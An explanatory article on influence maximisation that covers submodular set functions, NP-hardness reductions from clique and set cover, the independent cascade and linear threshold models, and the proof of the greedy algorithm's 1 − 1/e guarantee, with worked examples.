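# Influence maximisation and its NP-hardness: choosing the few users or training points that most affect a prediction

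## The selection problem and what makes it hard

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a small group from a large pool of candidates so that the group's combined effect is as large as possible. The name comes from the study of social networks, where, for example, a company that can give free samples to a hundred people wants to find the hundred whose recommendations will spread the product furthest. In machine learning, someone deciding how far to trust a model's prediction may want to find the few training examples whose removal would change that prediction most after retraining.

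The word "influence" has a different meaning in each setting. In a network it passes from person to person: one friend persuades another, who persuades a third. In machine learning it is the effect of data on a fitted model, and nothing spreads. A training example has influence on a prediction if the model would predict something else without it. (The influence function, a common tool for estimating that effect, belongs to this second meaning and has nothing to do with networks.)

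The classic problem of choosing influential users is deciding whom to recruit to pass on a product or an idea. Choosing influential data points comes up in more varied settings. Researchers may want to know which users of a recommender system most affect what it recommends to everyone else, or whether dropping a few households from a trial of microcredit, small loans to poor borrowers, would overturn the trial's finding. The same question applies to the rows of data behind any regression and to the training examples behind an image or text classifier's answer. In a defensive version of the problem, engineers build an ensemble, a group of models that vote, so that they can certify that no small set of training examples could change the vote.

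### Candidates, budget and value

All of these have one mathematical form. Let V be the set of n candidates. The budget k is the largest number of them that anyone may choose. A set function f gives every possible subset of V a value. The task is to find

max f(S) over all subsets S of V with at most k members.

In the network, f(S) is the number of people the idea eventually reaches if the members of S start spreading it. With training data, f(S) is the change in the prediction after removing S and refitting the model. In the review *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Bilmes (2022) uses the same form to describe placing k sensors and choosing k documents to represent a whole collection.

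The number of possible groups is enormous, but that alone doesn't make the problem hard. With 1,000 candidates and a budget of 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them every second would need more than eight million years. But if f is additive, meaning that the value of a group is the sum of its members' separate values, it is enough to score each candidate once, sort the scores and take the top ten, leaving out anyone whose score is negative. Any other group of ten has at least one member from outside the top ten, and replacing that member with a missing candidate from the top ten never lowers the total.

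The difficulty comes from interaction, when one candidate's worth depends on who else is in the group.

### Three candidates, three versions

Suppose we can choose two of three people, A, B and C, who would bring in 5, 4 and 3 customers on their own. These individual values stay the same throughout, and only the values of the pairs change.

| Version | A and B | A and C | B and C | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
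| Additive | 9 | 8 | 7 | A and B |
| Overlapping | 6 | 8 | 7 | A and C |
| Reinforcing | 9 | 8 | 12 | B and C |

In the additive version, A, B and C have separate circles of friends, so their values add up. In the overlapping version, A would have brought in three of B's four customers anyway, so A and B together are worth 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. In the reinforcing version, five more people buy only if they hear about the product from both B and C, which raises that pair's value from 7 to 12.

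One-pass ranking scores each candidate once, on its own, and selects the k highest. It selects A and B in all three versions, which is correct in only one. No refinement of the ranking can help, because the individual scores are the same in every version and so cannot be used to identify the true one.

Adaptive greedy selection chooses one candidate at a time and rescores the rest after each choice. In the overlapping version, once A is chosen, B would add only 1 customer and C would add 3, so the method chooses C. This gives the best pair here, though the method does not always find the best group in overlapping problems. It fails on the reinforcing version, where A still scores highest in the first round and B scores higher than C in the second. The method ends with 9, when B and C together would have given 12. To find that pair, it would have had to score B and C together.

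### Marginal gain, monotone, submodular

The quantity that the adaptive method recomputes is the marginal gain, the amount by which the value rises when one candidate v joins those already chosen:

f(v | S) = f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S).

A set function is monotone if it never falls when a candidate joins, so that every marginal gain is zero or more. It is submodular if a candidate's marginal gain never grows as the chosen set grows. Formally, whenever X is contained in Y and v is outside Y,

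f(v | X) ≥ f(v | Y).

This inequality applies the economic idea of diminishing returns to sets. If it always runs the other way, the function is supermodular and has increasing returns. An additive function is both submodular and supermodular, because an element's marginal gain is the same whichever set it joins.

The overlapping version is submodular. B adds 4 to an empty group but only 1 to a group that contains A. The reinforcing version is not submodular, because C adds 3 to an empty group and 8 after B has been added. Both versions are monotone. Neither property implies the other. For example, an additive function with one harmful candidate is submodular but not monotone.

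Many set functions are neither submodular nor supermodular. Bilmes illustrates this with what a person would pay in the morning for coffee, tea, milk and lemon. Coffee and tea overlap, because either one will wake you up. Milk and coffee reinforce each other. The values of milk and lemon simply add when the two are on their own, but they overlap when tea is added, because nobody wants both in the same cup. So knowing how every pair interacts in isolation is not enough to determine how the pairs interact when other items are present.

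The overlap that produces diminishing returns when candidates are added produces increasing losses when they are removed. Suppose A and B from the overlapping version have both been recruited and together bring in 6 customers. Removing A loses only 2 customers, because B still reaches three of A's five. Removing B loses 1. Removing both loses 6, twice the sum of the separate losses. In general, if the value of the remaining set is submodular, the loss from removing a set is supermodular. Two near-identical training examples can behave this way, since removing either one hardly changes the model while the other is still there. This is a reason to be careful when applying results about recruiting people to deleting data.

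When the best group is too hard to find, we can look for one that is provably not much worse. The approximation ratio of a method is the fraction of the best possible value that it is guaranteed to reach. The survey *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (2019) writes the guarantee as f(G)/f(O) ≥ β, where G is the greedy solution and O is the optimal one. The guarantee has to hold for every instance of the problem, so it is much stronger than a good result on one instance. In the reinforcing example, the adaptive method reached 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. If the value of B and C together were raised to 12,000, the method would still return a group worth 9. It therefore has no useful ratio for reinforcing functions in general, but for functions that are monotone and submodular it always reaches at least about 63 per cent of the best value.

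### When f is a black box

With no restriction on f, finding the best group of k candidates can require checking essentially every group, if the only way to learn about f is to query the value of one group at a time. Bilmes gives an example in which one secret group has a high value and all the others have the same low value. Each query returns that low value until the search reaches the secret group, which in the worst case happens only after essentially all the groups have been checked. The error from stopping early can be arbitrarily large.

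This problem is hard because information is missing, so no better algorithm would help. Bilmes points out that this holds whether or not P equals NP. The secret-group function is not submodular, so there is still some hope for functions that are. But some problems remain hard even when f is submodular and fully known, and explaining them requires some complexity theory.

### P, NP and reductions

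Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. Trying every subset is not fast in this sense, because each extra candidate doubles the number of subsets.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast method can check a "yes" once somebody supplies a solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. The selection problem becomes a yes-or-no question when one asks whether any group of at most k candidates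 is worth at least t. This question is in NP if f is quick to compute, because one can check a proposed group by computing its value under f and comparing that value with t.

Everything in P is also in NP. Whether everything in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question.

Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example closer to social networks. A Meta employee with the whole Facebook friendship graph is told to find a clique of 300 users, meaning a group who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. This is also a selection problem, with f(S) as the number of friendships inside the group S. A clique of 300 has 44,850 friendships, the most possible for a group of that size. The function is reinforcing, because a new member adds one friendship for each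 friend they already have in the group.

Clique belongs to a family of problems, including colouring maps and planning a salesman's shortest tour, that are linked by reductions. A reduction is a fast method for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this sense, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

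A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem, such as clique, to it. A reduction in the other direction, from the new problem to clique, would show only that the new problem is no harder than clique, which is also true of easy problems.

P versus NP is still open, and on 3 December 2026 Fortnow described it on Computational Complexity as the biggest open problem in mathematics. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. But algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof gives no technique for proving P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. Until someone proves P ≠ NP, the claim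 that an NP-hard problem has no fast exact method needs the condition "unless P = NP".

### Maximum coverage

The standard hard problem for choosing a group is maximum coverage. Given a list of sets, which may share elements, and a budget k, the task is to choose at most k sets whose union is as large as possible. Althoff (2020), in slides for a University of Washington course on machine learning for big data, writes the objective as a set function F(S), the size of the union of the sets chosen in S.

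Coverage is about as well behaved as a function can be when the choices interact. Adding a set never shrinks the union, so F is monotone. An element new to a large union is also new to any smaller union inside it, so F is submodular. The input also lists every set in full. Coverage is also the simplest model of recruitment, in which each candidate reaches a fixed, known list of people and the recruiter wants to reach as many different people as possible.

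The selection problem is nevertheless NP-hard, as a reduction from clique shows. Suppose there are n people and the question is whether q of them form a clique, meaning they are all friends with each other. The elements to cover are the pairs of people who are not friends, and each person's set contains the non-friend pairs that he or she belongs to. The budget is n − q, and the selection problem is to decide whether the chosen people's sets can cover every pair. If they can, every non-friend pair includes a chosen person, so the remaining people, of whom there are at least q, are all friends. Conversely, if q people form a clique, everyone else's sets together cover every non-friend pair.

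For example, suppose five people are all friends except for the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5. A search for a clique of three has a budget of two. Persons 2 and 4 cover all three pairs, and the remaining people, 1, 3 and 5, are mutual friends. A search for a clique of four has a budget of one. Person 2 covers the most pairs, but only two of the three, so no clique of four exists.

Building the pairs takes little time even for a large network. A fast exact method for maximum coverage would therefore also solve clique quickly, and so every problem in NP. Any selection problem that contains maximum coverage as a special case is at least as hard.

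### What worst case means

Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a method that is both fast and exact on every instance, but a particular instance may still be easy. If the sets in a coverage problem don't overlap, the function is additive and sorting solves it. If the budget is two and there are 1,000 candidates, a computer can try all 499,500 pairs. The hardness proof relies on budgets that grow with the problem and overlaps intricate enough to encode the clique problem.

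A problem's hardness in theory doesn't determine its hardness in practice. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, and P ≠ NP might coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. He gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). AI had just refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and people were discussing whether some version of the new algorithm could help with satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Fortnow predicted that it would never beat conflict-driven clause learning, which people already use to solve such problems.

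## Choosing whom to recruit in a social network

Direct marketers traditionally send a customer an offer if her own likely purchases are worth more than the cost of reaching her. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson pointed out that this ignores her network value, the expected profit from the people she persuades to buy, the people they persuade, and so on. A customer whose own purchases will never cover the cost of a free sample may still be worth recruiting if she persuades enough friends to buy. The company may also not need to give a sample to a keen buyer whose friends will persuade her to buy anyway.

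To test the idea, Domingos and Richardson needed a network where they knew how people influence each other. They used EachMovie, a film recommendation site with 2.8 million ratings from 72,916 users, where one user influences another by changing what the site recommends. They wanted to find the set of customers with the highest total expected profit. They assumed this would require trying every combination, so they proposed three shortcuts. The fastest scored each customer once, independently of the others, and kept everyone who was worth more than they cost. The slowest, hill-climbing, was adaptive greedy selection. Domingos and Richardson didn't prove that the problem was hard, or that any of the shortcuts came close to the best answer.

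A year later, Richardson and Domingos made the problem easy by changing the model. *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing* treats each person's probability of buying as a weighted sum of their own inclination and their neighbours' probabilities. In this linear model, recruiting one person has the same effect on the network whoever else the company recruits, so the effects add up and the company can compute the best plan directly. They applied the model to a network of more than 75,000 people on Epinions, a review site whose users list the reviewers they trust. They thought the linear form was a reasonable approximation when all the probabilities are small, but it leaves out the overlap between recruits.

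In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos still accounted for the overlap and turned the question into a precise optimisation problem. They replaced the profit calculation with a fixed budget of k people and described how the product spreads one step at a time. They published a longer journal version under the same title in 2015.

### Two models of spread

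The network is a directed graph. Each person is a node, and an edge from u to v means that u can influence v. A person is inactive until they adopt the product and active from then on. The company activates a seed set A of k people. The value of the seed set, σ(A), is the expected number of active people, including the seeds, when adoption stops spreading. Influence maximisation is the problem of finding the set of k seeds with the largest σ(A).

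In the independent cascade model, every edge from u to v has a probability p(u,v). The process runs as follows.

1. At step 0, the seeds become active.
2. At each later step, everyone who became active in the step before gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour they point to. The attempt succeeds with the probability on the edge, independently of everything that has happened so far.
3. The process stops when a step produces nobody new.

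Suppose Ana can influence Ben and Cleo, who can each influence Dev. All four edges have probability 0.5, and Ana is the only seed. At step 1 she tries to persuade both Ben and Cleo and, say, succeeds only with Ben. At step 2 Ben tries to persuade Dev and fails. Ana has used up her one chance with Cleo, so the cascade ends with two active people.

Other runs end differently, and σ averages over all of them. Ben and Cleo each become active with probability 0.5. Dev stays inactive only if both routes to him fail. Each route works with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Dev becomes active with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. Including Ana herself, σ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4375 = 2.4375. With Ben as the only seed, σ is 1.5, and with both Ana and Ben it is 3.125. Ben therefore adds only 0.6875 when Ana is already a seed, because she might have persuaded him anyway and might also have reached Dev through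 Cleo.

In the linear threshold model, people respond to the combined influence of their friends. Each person v assigns every neighbour w a weight b(v,w), and these weights add up to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and becomes active as soon as the total weight of their active neighbours reaches it. The thresholds are random because the company doesn't know how easily each person is persuaded.

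Suppose every weight between the same four people is 0.5, and the thresholds come out as 0.3 for Ben, 0.8 for Cleo and 0.6 for Dev. Ana puts a pressure of 0.5 on each of her friends, which is enough for Ben to join but not Cleo. Ben then puts 0.5 on Dev, who needs 0.6, so the process stops. Ben's pressure on Dev remains, however, and if the company later recruited Cleo, the total would reach 1 and Dev would join. In the cascade model, Ben couldn't try again after failing to recruit Dev.

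### Why choosing the seeds is NP-hard

Kempe and colleagues proved that influence maximisation is NP-hard for cascades by a reduction from set cover. Given m sets that together contain n elements, set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k of the sets contain all n. This is the version of maximum coverage in which the chosen sets must cover everything, and the earlier reduction from clique already showed that this version is NP-hard.

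For any set cover problem, we can build a network with one node for each set and one for each element. The only edges run from each set to its elements, and each edge has probability 1. Some k sets cover all n elements if and only if some k seeds activate n + k nodes.

One direction is immediate. If k sets cover all n elements, choosing their nodes as seeds activates every element's node in one step, for a total of n + k active nodes.

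For the other direction, suppose that some k seeds activate at least n + k nodes. No edge leads into a set node, so a set node can be active only if it is a seed. If a of the k seeds are set nodes, at most a + n nodes are active. This total can reach n + k only if a = k and all n elements are active. Every seed is then a set node, so each element was activated by a chosen set that contains it, and the k chosen sets form a cover.

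*Viral Marketing and the Diffusion of Trends on Social Networks* (Wortman, 2008) gives a small example with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4}, where n = 4 is the number of elements and k = 2 is the budget. Choosing the first two sets activates their own two nodes and all four elements, for a total of n + k = 6. Choosing the last two activates only five nodes, because neither set contains element 1.

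Nothing in this network is random, since every attempt succeeds, and one simulation gives the exact value of any seed set. So the hardness comes entirely from the overlap between sets. (On general networks even computing σ(A) exactly is hard, which is a separate problem.)

The reduction needs a small change to show that approximation is hard too. The seeds count towards the total, so a poor choice of k sets can still score well because its k seeds are counted. Kempe and colleagues therefore gave each element n copies in the journal version. Seeds that cover c elements now activate k + nc nodes, so the seeds themselves add little to the total. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best value for maximum coverage, and this limit carries over to cascades.

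For thresholds, the reduction starts from vertex cover. Given a network of friendships, the problem is to choose k people so that every friendship includes at least one of them. This is also a problem we have met already, because the clique reduction asked for people who cover every non-friend pair. To turn it into a threshold problem, let friends influence each other in both directions, and let each person divide a total weight of 1 equally among their friends. (People with no friends can be left out.)

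If the seeds form a vertex cover, all the friends of anyone who isn't a seed are seeds. The pressure on that person is 1, which meets any threshold, so the whole network becomes active. If the seeds are not a vertex cover, at least one pair of friends is outside the seed set. When both friends have thresholds close enough to 1, neither can become active unless the other already is, so both stay inactive. This happens with positive probability, so the expected spread is less than n. A seed set therefore has σ(A) = n exactly when it is a vertex cover.

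For example, take five people whose only friendships are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5. Seeds 2 and 4 cover all three friendships, and all five people become active. Seeds 1 and 4 leave the friendship between 2 and 3 uncovered. Person 2 then feels a pressure of only 0.5, from person 1, and becomes active half the time. Person 3 becomes active only when person 2 does, so the expected spread is 4.

### Tossing the coins in advance

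The hardness proofs do not show how σ behaves on an ordinary network, where success is uncertain and influence travels along many paths. Each seed changes which attempts take place, so it is hard to tell directly whether a new seed's marginal gain shrinks as the seed set grows. Kempe and colleagues avoided this difficulty by treating the coins that decide whether attempts succeed as if they were all tossed before the spread begins.

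In the cascade model, each edge gets at most one activation attempt, which succeeds with a fixed probability. We can toss the coins for all the edges at the start and look at each result when the attempt happens, because this is equivalent to tossing each coin at that moment. An edge is live if its coin came up as a success and blocked otherwise. A person ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to them from some seed.

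In Ana's cascade above, the edge from Ana to Ben was live, and the edges from Ana to Cleo and from Ben to Dev were blocked. The coin for the edge from Cleo to Dev didn't matter, because Cleo never became active. The order in which people make their attempts doesn't matter either.

Once all the coins have landed, the randomness is gone. Write X for one complete outcome, and R(v, X) for the set of people whom v can reach along live edges, including v. The number of people whom the seed set A activates in outcome X is

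σ_X(A) = the size of the union of R(v, X) over all v in A.

This is the objective of maximum coverage, so σ_X is monotone and submodular. The expected spread is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

σ(A) = Σ Prob[X] · σ_X(A).

If a candidate's marginal gain never increases in any single outcome as the seed set grows, its weighted average over all outcomes can't increase either. So σ is monotone and submodular for every network and every choice of edge probabilities.

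Ana's network has 16 equally likely outcomes. Once Ana is a seed, adding Ben as a second seed gains nobody in some of them, because she already reaches him and everyone he could reach. In the others, it gains either Ben alone or Ben and Dev. Ben's marginal gain of 0.6875 is the average number of people he adds across all 16 outcomes.

The live-edge argument also turns influence maximisation into a coverage problem, and algorithms still use this. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) reduces influence maximisation under the independent cascade model to maximum coverage. The hardness proof used the opposite reduction, from coverage to a cascade.

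The argument for the threshold model can't simply draw all the thresholds at the start, because the spread for fixed thresholds need not be submodular. Suppose that Dev's threshold is 0.6 again. Ben alone activates only himself and Cleo alone activates only herself, but together they also activate Dev. Adding Cleo therefore increases the spread by 1 when the seed set is empty and by 2 when it contains Ben, which is the reinforcing pattern.

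Kempe and colleagues found a different way to choose live edges at random for the threshold model. Each person v chooses at most one of the edges that lead to them, taking the edge from w with probability b(v,w) and no edge with the remaining probability. The chosen edges are live and the others are blocked. The set of people reachable from the seeds along live edges then has the same probability distribution as the set of people who become active in the threshold model.

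To see why, consider someone who is still inactive after several steps. Their threshold must be above the pressure they felt before the latest recruits joined. Given that, the chance that the latest recruits tip them over is

(weight of the newly active neighbours) / (1 − weight of those active before).

We can instead reveal the live edges gradually. If a person's live edge doesn't come from any of the earlier active neighbours, the chance that it comes from one of the new ones is the same fraction. The two processes therefore have the same probabilities at every step, so their final active sets have the same distribution. The rest of the argument is the same as for cascades, so σ is again submodular.

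The two models can still give different numbers. With Ana as the only seed, Dev becomes active with probability 0.5 in the threshold model and 0.4375 in the cascade model. The cascade probability is lower because both routes to Dev can succeed at once, and the second success adds nothing. In the threshold model, at most one live edge leads to Dev, so both routes can't succeed at once.

Since σ is monotone and submodular in both models, adaptive greedy selection comes with its 63 per cent guarantee.

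### Persuading one person

Sometimes only one person matters, such as the buyer for a large chain of shops. The company wants the k seeds that give this target, t, the best chance of becoming active. The answer is obvious if t can be a seed, so suppose the company can't recruit t directly. *Personalized influence maximization on social networks* (2013) poses the problem of finding the k users with the most influence on a given target, and notes that methods designed for the whole network are often biased towards the target itself.

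The problem is no easier when there is only one person to persuade. To show this, we can add that person to the set cover network as a node t, with an edge from each element to t. The edges from sets to elements keep probability 1, and each edge into t has the same probability p, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the seeds activate c elements. Each makes one independent attempt on t and fails with probability 1 − p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^c, so t becomes active with probability

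1 − (1 − p)^c.

This rises whenever c rises, so the best seeds for persuading t are exactly those that activate the most elements. Choosing an element as a seed has no advantage over choosing a set that contains it, because the set activates that element and perhaps others. Finding the best k seeds for one person is therefore as hard as maximum coverage.

In Wortman's example with p = 0.1, the best pair of sets covers four elements and persuades t with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Either of the other pairs covers three elements and succeeds about 27 per cent of the time.

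The exact problem is hard for any p strictly between 0 and 1, but how hard it is to approximate depends on the size of p. If p is 0.5, five active elements persuade t with probability 97 per cent and ten with 99.9 per cent, so reaching half of the best possible coverage loses almost nothing. If p is tiny, the probability that c active elements persuade t, 1 − (1 − p)^c, is almost exactly pc, so half the coverage gives half the chance of success. With p small enough, for example 1/n², the 63 per cent limit for maximum coverage therefore applies to persuading one person as well. The problem is still hard even though this last step is nearly linear, because the sets overlap at the earlier step, when elements are activated.

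Kempe and colleagues allow each person to have a weight for how much their adoption is worth, and σ stays submodular for any non-negative weights. This includes the single-target problem, where t has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. In live-edge terms, each outcome is worth 1 if some seed has a live path to t and 0 otherwise. Once one seed has a path to t, a second adds nothing, so returns still diminish. However, when t's chance of joining is very small, it takes many more simulations to tell good seeds from bad ones.

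Much of the published work on a single target is about a slightly different choice. In *Maximizing Acceptance Probability for Active Friending in On-Line Social Networks* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2013), a user wants to befriend a stranger and first makes friends with people in between. The starting user is fixed, and the problem is to choose whom to invite. The hardness proof uses almost the same network, with the starting user placed above the sets, and the same formula for the target's chance of accepting. The budget has to be larger because the user must invite the elements and the target as well as the k sets.

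Choosing the people between the seeds and a target is hard in a different way from choosing the seeds, because one person may be useless without another. If the only route to the target runs through two strangers, inviting one of them achieves nothing, but inviting both opens the route. Zhang, Guo and colleagues showed in *Targeted Activation Probability Maximization Problem in Online Social Networks* (2021) that the target's activation probability is supermodular in their threshold version of this problem. In that version, at most one live edge leads to each person, so the probabilities of the different routes add up, and a route contributes only when everyone on it has been chosen. In their cascade version, the function is neither submodular nor supermodular, since people on the same route reinforce each other while separate routes overlap. Because the function isn't submodular in either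 version, the usual greedy guarantee fails in both.

*Target users' activation probability maximization with different seed set constraints* (2020) is closer to the derivation above because the company chooses the seeds. It proves that a constrained version of the problem is NP-hard in a model where influence weakens as it spreads.

### When people need several friends to join first

Both models of spread assume diminishing returns. The general threshold model drops this assumption. Each person v has a function f_v that maps the set of v's active friends to a number between 0 and 1, and v joins when that number reaches v's threshold. The function can take any form, as long as adding active friends never lowers its value. Someone may now ignore any one friend and join only when two particular friends have both joined, so the spread is no longer submodular in general.

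The 63 per cent guarantee no longer holds, and Kempe and colleagues showed that no useful guarantee can replace it. Their proof adds a large crowd of people to the set cover network, each of whom joins only when all n elements are active. If some k sets cover every element, seeding those sets brings in the whole crowd. Otherwise, the only crowd members who join are those the company recruits directly.

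Suppose there are 100 elements, a budget of 10 and a crowd of a million. The best seed set activates at least 1,000,110 people if a cover exists and fewer than 110 if not. A method that always reached at least 1 per cent of the best value would activate more than 10,000 people in the first case, which is impossible in the second, so we could tell from its answer whether a cover exists. Therefore, no fast method can guarantee even 1 per cent of the best value unless P = NP.

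Making the crowd larger rules out even weaker guarantees. In a network of N people, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the best spread, for any ε above 0. Any single seed gets within a factor of N, because the seed itself is active and the spread can't exceed N. So unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a much better result on every network.

The same kind of result holds when everyone has a known, fixed threshold such as one half, and for the general model that Domingos and Richardson used in 2001. Fixed thresholds are plausible. Wortman gives the example of chat software, where a person switches to a new program once a large enough share of their friends use it, so the first friend to switch may make no difference.

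The voter model is at the other extreme. In it, everyone repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour and can change back. As Wortman reports, Even-Dar and Shapira showed that if everyone costs the same to recruit, choosing the people with the most connections is exactly optimal. The value of a group is the sum of its members' individual values, as in the linear model for Epinions.

For cases between these extremes, Kempe and colleagues conjectured that if every individual's f_v is monotone and submodular (has diminishing returns) and the thresholds are uniformly random, then the spread through the whole network is submodular too. Mossel and Roch (2009) proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. Their theorem also covers any monotone, submodular value placed on the final set of active people, so it includes the case of a single target.

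That condition depends on the thresholds being uniform. Mossel and Roch note that changing the functions f_v can represent any other distribution of thresholds, but the theorem then requires the changed functions to be submodular. Suppose everyone's threshold is random but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A person with ten equally weighted friends won't be persuaded by the first three, but may be by the fifth. The effect of each additional friend therefore grows before it shrinks, so the theorem no longer applies.

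## Greedy selection and its 63 per cent guarantee

Computer scientists usually call adaptive greedy selection "the greedy algorithm". In each of k rounds, it adds the candidate with the largest marginal gain, and it never removes a candidate it has added. With 1,000 candidates and a budget of 10, this takes just under 10,000 evaluations of f.

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if f is monotone, submodular and never negative, the greedy group achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best group's value. The live-edge argument shows that the expected spread σ meets all three conditions, so Kempe and colleagues could apply the theorem to recruitment.

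### The proof

Let O be a best group of at most k candidates, and let S_i be the greedy group after i rounds. The proof tracks the gap between their values, g_i = f(O) − f(S_i).

1. f(O) ≤ f(S_i ∪ O). This line uses monotonicity: adding the greedy group's members to O can't lower its value. So adding all of O to S_i would gain at least g_i.
2. f(S_i ∪ O) − f(S_i) ≤ Σ f(o | S_i), where the sum runs over the members o of O that are not yet in S_i. This line uses submodularity. Imagine adding those members to S_i one at a time. Each joins a group at least as large as S_i, so each gains at most what it would have gained by joining S_i directly.
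3. By lines 1 and 2, the separate gains of the missing members add up to at least g_i. There are at most k of them, so at least one has a gain of g_i/k or more.
4. The greedy algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gain, so it gains at least g_i/k too. Therefore g_{i+1} ≤ (1 − 1/k) g_i.
5. The gap at the start is at most f(O), because f(∅) isn't negative. After k rounds, g_k ≤ (1 − 1/k)^k f(O).
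6. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) for every x, (1 − 1/k)^k is at most 1/e. At most 1/e of the gap is left, so f(S_k) ≥ (1 − 1/e) f(O).

The algorithm may never choose a member of O. The proof requires only that, at each step, some member of O would close at least 1/k of the gap, because the algorithm always chooses someone who adds at least as much.

Without monotonicity, line 1 can fail. Suppose each ordinary recruit brings in one customer. One celebrity brings in two but drives away everyone the other recruits attract. A group with the celebrity is then worth 2, and any other group is worth its number of members. This function is submodular, since the celebrity adds less to a larger group. The greedy algorithm picks the celebrity first, after which nobody adds anything, so it ends with 2 customers when k ordinary recruits would have brought in k.

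Bilmes points out that the exact guarantee, 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, is higher for small budgets. It is 100 per cent when choosing one candidate, 75 per cent for two and 65 per cent for ten, and it never falls below 63.2 per cent, however large the budget or the pool of candidates.

The same proof applies when a company recruits more people than the group it compares itself with. After 2k rounds, at most 1/e² of the initial gap to the best k seeds remains, so 20 greedy seeds reach at least 86 per cent of what the best 10 could.

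On a network, the algorithm has to estimate σ by simulation, so it may choose someone whose true gain is slightly below the largest. If the shortfall is never more than η, each round adds at most η to the gap, and the k rounds together add at most kη. Kempe and colleagues therefore state their guarantee as 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε can be made as small as desired by running more simulations.

### A case where the greedy algorithm misses the best pair

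Suppose the greedy algorithm can choose two of A, B and C, where A reaches people {1, 2, 3, 4}, B reaches {1, 2, 5} and C reaches {3, 4, 6}. In the first round it takes A, which adds 4 people, while B and C would add 3 each. In the second round B would add only person 5 and C only person 6. Either choice brings the total to 5 people, but B and C together would reach all 6.

A was the best single choice, but B and C together reach everyone A reaches. The algorithm can't drop A after picking it, even if adding B and C makes A redundant.

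The gap to the best value starts at 6. With k = 2, each round must, by the proof, close at least half of the remaining gap. The first round closes 4, and the second closes 1 of the remaining 2. Greedy selection therefore reaches 5 of 6, or 83 per cent of the best value, which is above the guaranteed 75 per cent.

The algorithm can also do exactly as badly as the bound allows. Let B reach people 1 to 4, C reach people 5 to 8, and A reach people 1, 2, 5 and 6. All three tie in the first round. If the algorithm picks A, adding either B or C brings the total to only 6 people, whereas B and C together reach all 8.

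Lines 1 and 2 of the proof hold for any group S, so we can also use them to check a particular result. No group of k candidates can be worth more than f(S) plus the k largest marginal gains from adding a candidate to S. In the six-person example, the greedy algorithm chooses A and B, which together reach 5 people, and the only remaining candidate, C, would add one. No pair can therefore reach more than 5 + 1 = 6 people, so we know that the greedy pair is worth at least five-sixths of the best pair without having to evaluate B and C together.

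### Why no fast algorithm can guarantee more

Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage can have a better guarantee than the greedy algorithm unless P = NP. Under that condition, for any ε above 0, no such algorithm can always reach 1 − 1/e + ε of the best coverage. The limit applies even to algorithms that only estimate how much the best k sets cover, without finding them.

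This theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP. The result in the paper's title is about a different task, covering everything with as few sets as possible. For that result, Feige had to make the stronger assumption that no algorithm solves every problem in NP in time n^O(log log n), which is only slightly slower than polynomial. The two results are easy to confuse because Feige first derives the coverage limit from the set cover limit. If an algorithm beat 1 − 1/e, running it repeatedly on whatever was still uncovered would cover everything with fewer sets than the set cover limit allows. That argument relies on the stronger assumption, so Feige then gives a direct proof that needs only P ≠ NP. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would therefore leave the coverage limit intact.

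A cube of 27 points, three along each edge, illustrates where the number 1 − 1/e comes from. The available sets are flat slices of nine points each. Three parallel slices cover the whole cube, but three slices in different directions overlap, and each misses two-thirds of the points the others leave uncovered. They leave 27 × (2/3)³ = 8 points and cover 19, or 70 per cent. In an m-dimensional cube with m points along each edge, m slices in different directions leave a share of (1 − 1/m)^m uncovered. This is the same expression as in the greedy proof, and it approaches 1/e as m grows.

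Feige's reduction links many such cubes to a logical formula. Each set contains slices of many cubes, and choosing sets corresponds to assigning values to the formula's variables. If some assignment makes the whole formula true, the matching sets cut every cube into parallel slices and cover all the points. If every assignment breaks at least a fixed fraction of the formula's conditions, any choice of sets within the budget cuts most cubes in mixed directions and covers little more than 63 per cent of the points. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed even 64 per cent of the best possible coverage could distinguish them by checking whether its chosen sets covered at least 64 per cent of the points.

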